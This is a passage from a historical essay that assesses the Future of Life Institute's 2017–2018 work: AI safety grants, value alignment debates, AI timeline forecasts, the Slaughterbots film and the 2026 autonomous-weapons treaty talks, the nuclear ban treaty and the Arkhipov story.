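1. A person faces a question that is too hard to answer alone, and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current AI system answer the smaller questions, and the person combines the answers.
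3. Developers train a new AI system to produce the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new, more capable system as helpers.

At each step, the person and the helpers together should be more capable than the system they are training. This works only if people can break hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces. Evans proposed testing this with people in place of the AI helpers, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for better AI. But some thinking may not divide up this way. Someone who reads one page of a novel cannot judge its plot, and a thousand readers with a page each may not do much better.

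Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University received $276,000 for the most theoretical of the four. Hutter had developed a mathematical definition of an ideal general agent, which considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. According to Hutter, the agent does not model itself reliably, explore safely or account for other agents, and nobody knows how to give it goals that match human values. Hutter later co-wrote a design for an agent that has no incentive to seek power outside a sealed room. Such results are proofs about idealised agents, and applying them to the neural networks that companies build requires further argument.

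None of these four worked on the method that companies came to rely on most, in which people rate an AI system's behaviour and the system learns from the ratings. In the 2017 talk, Dewey singled out joint research on this method by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and companies later used versions of it to train their chatbots. Dorsa Sadigh's $250,000 project at Stanford was similar. Sadigh wanted to learn people's differing preferences by asking them to compare options. The same method served near-term products and long-term safety, so FLI's line between the two was less clear than it looked in 2017.

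### Whose values, and who decides?

Learning what people prefer doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) includes the related question of whether there is a minimal set of values that almost everyone in a group would accept.

Chita-Tegmark and Perry had just taken up the problem at a workshop in Long Beach, California. FLI organised it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. According to the programme (Future of Life Institute, 2017), philosophers, social scientists, political scientists and AI researchers discussed who should have the right to decide when values conflict, and what social or political process should determine both the values and the "we" who hold them. The short talks included the philosopher Thomas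 Metzinger's on five variants of the value alignment problem and Joshua Cohen's on equality. Patrick Lin, who had found this discussion missing at Asilomar, spoke on moral grey areas.

Chita-Tegmark said afterwards that people need to ask whose values to build into AI, who takes part in that conversation and who gets left out. Perry's main conclusion was that value alignment includes ethics and governance as well as technical research. Dewey, however, defined misalignment as an AI system failing to do what its operators intend, and treated the danger that a government or company would use AI against most people's interests as a separate, "strategic" risk.

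Dewey's narrower definition is easier to work with, because a researcher can test whether a system follows its operator's instructions without first settling what justice requires. But a system that is perfectly aligned in this sense could serve a dictator, so "alignment" means less here than it seems to. Perry's definition treats the dictator as part of the problem, but this makes the problem so large that nobody could say when they had solved it.

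Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2017 that designers who let an AI system learn its values from people still have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. There is no neutral technical way to avoid these decisions. For example, suppose two people slightly prefer one policy and a third strongly prefers another. The first policy wins if the designers count votes, but the second may win if they add up how strongly people feel.

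Chita-Tegmark also described Russell's worry about *enfeeblement*, in which people lose abilities because they let machines do the mental work that maintained those abilities. This can happen even if the machines do exactly what people ask, since people ask for the help. Chita-Tegmark thought psychologists could contribute by helping to design machines that make people more capable.

### Two maps and a podcast

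Researchers from different fields also needed to understand one another's terms. For Asilomar, Mallah had prepared a map of technical safety research with hundreds of topics and the links between them. The *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape* is an interactive version that shows definitions when the reader hovers over a topic. Mallah also turned the content into a paper, and FLI referred grant applicants to it. Perry's map, the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, adds ethics and governance.

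Perry hoped that teachers would use both, but there is little sign that the maps became standard references. One reader who came across the value alignment map around January 2021 found it useful but later recalled seeing few mentions of it elsewhere. The same reader could find no version of the accompanying document more recent than January 2017.

Perry had more success with a podcast on value alignment, which started in April 2018 and featured technical researchers as well as philosophers, psychologists and people who work on governance. Together with Conn's monthly series, it gave FLI 20 episodes and 83,000 listens for the year, nearly three times the 2017 audience. In a later FLI episode, Stuart Armstrong explained a plan for turning a person's preferences into a single utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome. Armstrong acknowledged that human values are changeable,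 manipulable and often contradictory, so working with even one person's values raises much the same difficulty that the Long Beach workshop had faced.

### When will powerful AI arrive?

Aguirre said on the podcast that the urgency of this work depends on how far away powerful AI is. He had attended a small workshop on the question that summer and was working on it through Metaculus, a forecasting website. He found that the question "when is really powerful AI going to appear?" is poorly defined, because it is unclear how powerful "really powerful" is and whether AI "appears" when a laboratory demonstrates it or when it becomes part of everybody's life.

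In a survey from the same year, forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues asked some machine learning researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined answer gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years. They asked other researchers a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the answer was about 120 years.

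Metaculus attaches written conditions to each question so that forecasts can be checked. Users assign probabilities to possible dates, and the site combines their forecasts and scores them once the event happens. A later question on "weakly general" AI, for example, requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, work out ambiguous sentences, do well on a school maths exam, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. These conditions are somewhat arbitrary, since an AI system could transform the economy and still fail to meet them because of the Atari game.

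Aguirre was a little nervous because the timelines "seemed to be getting shorter and shorter". Tegmark cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that he said had learned "from scratch in four hours" to crush the chess software that researchers had spent 30 years building. DeepMind's December 2017 paper mostly supports this. AlphaZero started with only the rules and random moves, and after four hours its estimated strength passed that of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The version that played a 100-game match against Stockfish had trained for about nine hours. It won 28 games and drew the other 72.

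AlphaZero needed only four hours partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice games. Tegmark also said that AlphaZero had defeated human players, but the paper reports only matches against other programs. Earlier systems had beaten the human champions. The result was also limited as evidence about AGI because few jobs are like chess, where fixed rules and a clear winner let a program play itself millions of times and measure exactly how well it did.

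People in FLI's circle gave broad forecasts at the time. When FLI announced the grants in July 2018, Aguirre said that the breakthroughs needed for AI as flexible and powerful as people "may take 50 years", or much less. Dewey put the chance of transformative AI (AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution) by 2036 at more than 10 percent.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If that pace continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second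 half of 2028. METR's tasks are largely in software, so this is not a date for AGI. But the trend makes Aguirre's "much less" look far more likely than the 50 years, and Dewey's 10 percent look too low.

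## Campaigns on weapons and outreach to the public

FLI saw autonomous weapons as a near-term danger. Tegmark said in the podcast that "we almost have the technology" and that someone only had to combine existing parts and mass-produce the result. FLI therefore wanted a treaty quickly, and in November 2017 it tried to scare people into demanding one.

### Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film that Stuart Russell made with FLI, opens with a product launch. A chief executive presents a palm-sized drone on stage in the style of Steve Jobs. The drone carries a camera, facial recognition software and a small explosive charge. It finds a dummy on the stage, flies up to its forehead and fires. The executive boasts that a swarm of them could kill the "bad" half of a city and spare the rest. In the news reports that follow, unknown attackers kill senators from one party, and then students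 who had shared a political video. At the end, Russell appears as himself and warns that time to prevent this is running out.

Russell presented the film in Geneva at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum where countries discuss autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the presentation as a side event.

The online audience was much larger, though it's hard to say how large. Tegmark spoke of more than 40 million views. The Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2017 gives about 60 million across different platforms, and the next year's report estimates 70 million. The day after the podcast came out, a critic of the film put the figure at "over 2 million". The critic may have counted only YouTube, where people usually choose what they watch. Facebook plays videos automatically and counts a view after three seconds, so many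 of the viewers FLI counted probably stopped watching before the part about the senators.

The critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Scharre called the film great propaganda and a miserable argument for a ban.

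Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drone. He objected to the rest of the plot, in which governments mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody develops a defence, and terrorists get hold of the drones and carry out coordinated attacks on a huge scale. He rated these assumptions from questionable to "completely fanciful", in a passage that the electrical engineer Robert Marks quotes in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

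Scharre also made an objection that is harder to answer. Terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and no treaty would take that technology away from them.

Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and Conn replied point by point in the same magazine in January 2018. They argue that a treaty can't stop someone from fixing a bomb to a hobby drone, but it can stop arms companies from making such weapons by the million, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps companies from selling nerve gas. Marks, who opposes a ban, thinks treaties restrain only honourable people and cites Syria's use of chemical weapons. The convention did not stop Syria, but its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, so a ban that some governments break can still eliminate many weapons.

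Scharre ended the exchange, part of which CNAS (2018) published, by saying that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and about how institutions react to new technology. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would launch larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarms, but not on a scale that would make drones weapons of mass destruction. Shortly before, a Russian air base in Syria had been attacked with 13 home-made drones.

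The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Governments now mass-produce millions of small lethal drones, although people steer most of them. Soldiers hang nets over roads near the front to keep drones out, a defense similar to chicken wire.

### Was 2018 a turning point?

Aguirre hoped 2018 would be a turning point on autonomous weapons, and Cussins wanted a louder call for a ban. The call grew louder at a large AI conference in July, where Tegmark announced a pledge never to help anyone develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2018, 244 organisations and 3,187 people from 90 countries signed. They included Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

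The pledge went further than FLI's earlier open letters because the signatories made a promise about their own conduct. But most of them had to give up little, since few were in the arms business. Such promises also do not always last. Google, which owns DeepMind, ruled out work on weapons in its 2018 AI principles but deleted that passage in February 2025.

A boycott that spring had a more definite result. KAIST, a South Korean technical university, planned to run an AI weapons laboratory jointly with a major arms company. With FLI's help, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised more than 50 colleagues from 30 countries to boycott the university. In less than a week, KAIST agreed not to research autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The boycott targeted a single institution that needed the researchers' goodwill, a tactic they could not use against the Russian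 army.

In September the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and cited three of FLI's open letters. The Parliament has no power over EU countries' armed forces, however, and the governments that mattered most had already taken positions. At the CCW in August, the United States, Russia and Israel were among the countries that opposed negotiating a treaty, and in November the CCW's members agreed only to continue discussions.

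Tegmark said in February 2019 that the effort had "collapsed", which was a little too strong, since the talks went on. Later that year the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. At their review conference in 2021 they again failed to agree on negotiations. So 2018 was not the turning point Aguirre wanted, though campaigners became better organised.

### How the 2026 talks lost the word "negotiate"

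By the autumn of 2026, most of the world's governments supported FLI's position. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

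On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Only about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules.

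The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide. They work by consensus, which in practice gives each of the 128 a veto. On the Monday Russia objected to the agenda. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules*, it also kept out observers such as the European Union, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Delegates carried on informally behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text as it changed:

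| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could quite explain |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
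| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold's account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, and he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But the news agencies describe the same outcome, and *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, also attributes the weakened result to Russia's opposition.

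The majority kept giving way because, under a consensus rule, a government that would be happy with no agreement can simply wait, while governments that want one get more nervous as the night goes on. Brazil's ambassador said during the talks that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". Russia was under no such pressure. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules.

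The members eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not require the instrument to be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

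In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called the decision an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". He seems to mean the UN General Assembly, where countries can decide by vote. Campaigners have gone outside the CCW before, when governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty elsewhere after the CCW had failed to ban landmines. But countries like Russia and the United States, which have the most advanced autonomous weapons, can stay away from talks held outside the CCW.

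### Do slaughterbots exist now?

In the same statement, Tegmark said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". In the podcast, nine years earlier, they "don't exist yet".

Tegmark's 2017 claim was right about the drones in the film, which are tiny, cheap and able to pick out a face, but it was already doubtful under a broader definition. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies around until it detects a radar and then crashes into it, though it targets machines rather than people. In 2021 UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. They called the drones autonomous weapons but did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person by itself. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022, Russell wrote that such weapons "exist now" and that armies were using them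 in some conflicts.

Tegmark's 2026 statement therefore reflects changes both in the weapons and in what FLI calls a slaughterbot. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the use of "AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A person still approves the target for many of those weapons. ABC News reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places, but that they had not been widely deployed. The phrase "don't exist yet" is out of date, but no one has shown that the film's swarms of face-hunting drones are real.

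### The nuclear ban treaty

Nuclear weapons were the one case in which campaigners had already done what Tegmark was now recommending. In October 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban, and no nuclear-armed country could veto the decision.

FLI joined the effort to ban nuclear weapons in early 2017, working with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). FLI collected signatures from 3,754 scientists in more than 100 countries for a letter supporting the treaty talks. The signatories included 31 Nobel laureates, Stephen Hawking and William Perry, a former US defence secretary. FLI presented the letter to delegates in March, when it had about 3,000 names, and in June it showed them a five-minute video of laureates and nuclear experts. On 7 July delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting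 against and Singapore abstaining. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

Conn says in the podcast that FLI "did what we could to help", which is about right. The treaty passed by 121 votes, so it would almost certainly have passed without the scientists. The letter was more useful for publicity, and The New York Times featured it.

FLI continued some of this work in 2018. In August, Conn helped organise a two-day meeting in Pretoria for 29 delegates from 20 African countries, two of which later signed the treaty.

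The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021, and 74 countries had joined by the end of 2025. Its members may not develop, possess, use or host nuclear weapons. As of 2026, it binds no NATO member and none of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, all of which stayed away from the negotiations.

FLI, which never expected the nuclear powers to sign up at once, hoped the treaty would make large arsenals shameful, so that public opinion and investors would push governments to cut them. There is little sign of that so far. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 in 2025. Supporters can reply that a stigma takes decades to work and that things might have been worse without the treaty, but both claims are hard to test.

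### Vasili Arkhipov and the Future of Life Award

FLI also tried to change attitudes to nuclear weapons by telling the story of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had died in 1998. It gave him its first Future of Life Award at a ceremony in London in October 2017. His daughter Elena and grandson Sergei came from Moscow to collect the $50,000, and Krakovna translated their speech for the audience. Chita-Tegmark took the train to Cambridge with them and looked at family photographs. Arkhipov had written on the back of one that it was his favourite because there was no glint in his eyes.

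On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Its batteries were running down, the crew were suffering from the heat, and the officers had lost contact with Moscow. In FLI's version, the captain thought they were under attack and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Arkhipov had a veto and "single-handedly" prevented the launch.

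Historians are less sure. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, who recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. His account does not describe a lone veto by Arkhipov. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive in Washington, who has studied the Soviet sources, notes that other submarine officers doubted parts of Orlov's story.

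Arkhipov gave a different version in 1997. In it the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, fired their guns and dazzled the officers with searchlights, which Savitsky could have taken for an attack.

Arkhipov was aboard, had authority and probably helped to keep the captain calm, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a launch. Nobody knows whether one torpedo would have started a world war, although it might well have. The story is still a good argument for FLI's cause, perhaps a better one without the lone hero, because a few exhausted men in a hot submarine came close to using a nuclear weapon without anyone in Washington or Moscow knowing.

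Chita-Tegmark says that Arkhipov helped to prevent "a second world war". She meant a third, since the second had ended 17 years earlier.

The 2018 award, also $50,000, went to the late Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. His daughter accepted it in New York after the United States refused his son a visa.

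### Translations and China

Stanley reported 55 translations of FLI's web pages in nine languages, including Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Volunteers had spent about 1,000 hours on them, or about 18 hours per translation. These figures fit 55 translations in total, although the annual report for 2017 describes the work as 55 pages translated "into 9 different languages", which sounds like nine versions of every page.

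By 2018, a team led by Na Li, FLI's volunteer of the year, had produced more than 30 Chinese translations, and Chinese was the fourth most common language among visitors to the site. The translated pages drew about 250,000 people that year, roughly the same as the year before.

Mallah's trip to China also depended on volunteers. George Godula, who lived in Shanghai, arranged for Mallah to take part in the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing, and others looked for people to meet. Stanley says FLI was responding partly to China's national objective "to become a leader in AI research by 2025".

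That combines two separate targets. The Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017 called for major breakthroughs by 2025, with some technologies and applications at a world-leading level. China was to lead the world overall and become its main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came out about three months after the Beijing conference, so it can't have prompted the trip, though China was already investing heavily in AI.

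### The book, the missing web pages and the young

Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a book about what superhuman AI could mean for humanity, came out in August 2017 and became a New York Times best seller. More than 50,000 people visited a related survey on FLI's site about what kind of future with superintelligence they would prefer. Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, went to many of the book talks and thought the questions had become far more sophisticated than a few years earlier. She hoped for a richer public debate in 2018.

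The audience grew that year. Tegmark's TED talk on AI, released in June, had 1.2 million views by the time of the annual report. FLI's introduction to the benefits and risks of AI had about 750,000 readers, up from just over 500,000. FLI published nothing to show whether the debate also became richer. People who go to hear an author talk about superintelligence are likely to ask good questions whether or not the wider debate has improved.

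Stanley had promised interactive pages on why countries keep nuclear weapons, but they seem not to have appeared. Although a volunteer, Jacob Beebe, had already researched why countries take the positions they do, the Future of Life Institute's report for 2018 lists new pages only on AI policy, biotechnology and nuclear divestment. The divestment page is useful for people who want to move their money out of companies that make nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain why countries keep them.

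Davey's wish to counter defeatism among the young was the most personal and the hardest to follow up. FLI reported no programme for young people in 2018 and no measure of how hopeful they felt. It did not take up a prominent project with a youth organisation until 2023, when it published policy proposals with Encode Justice.
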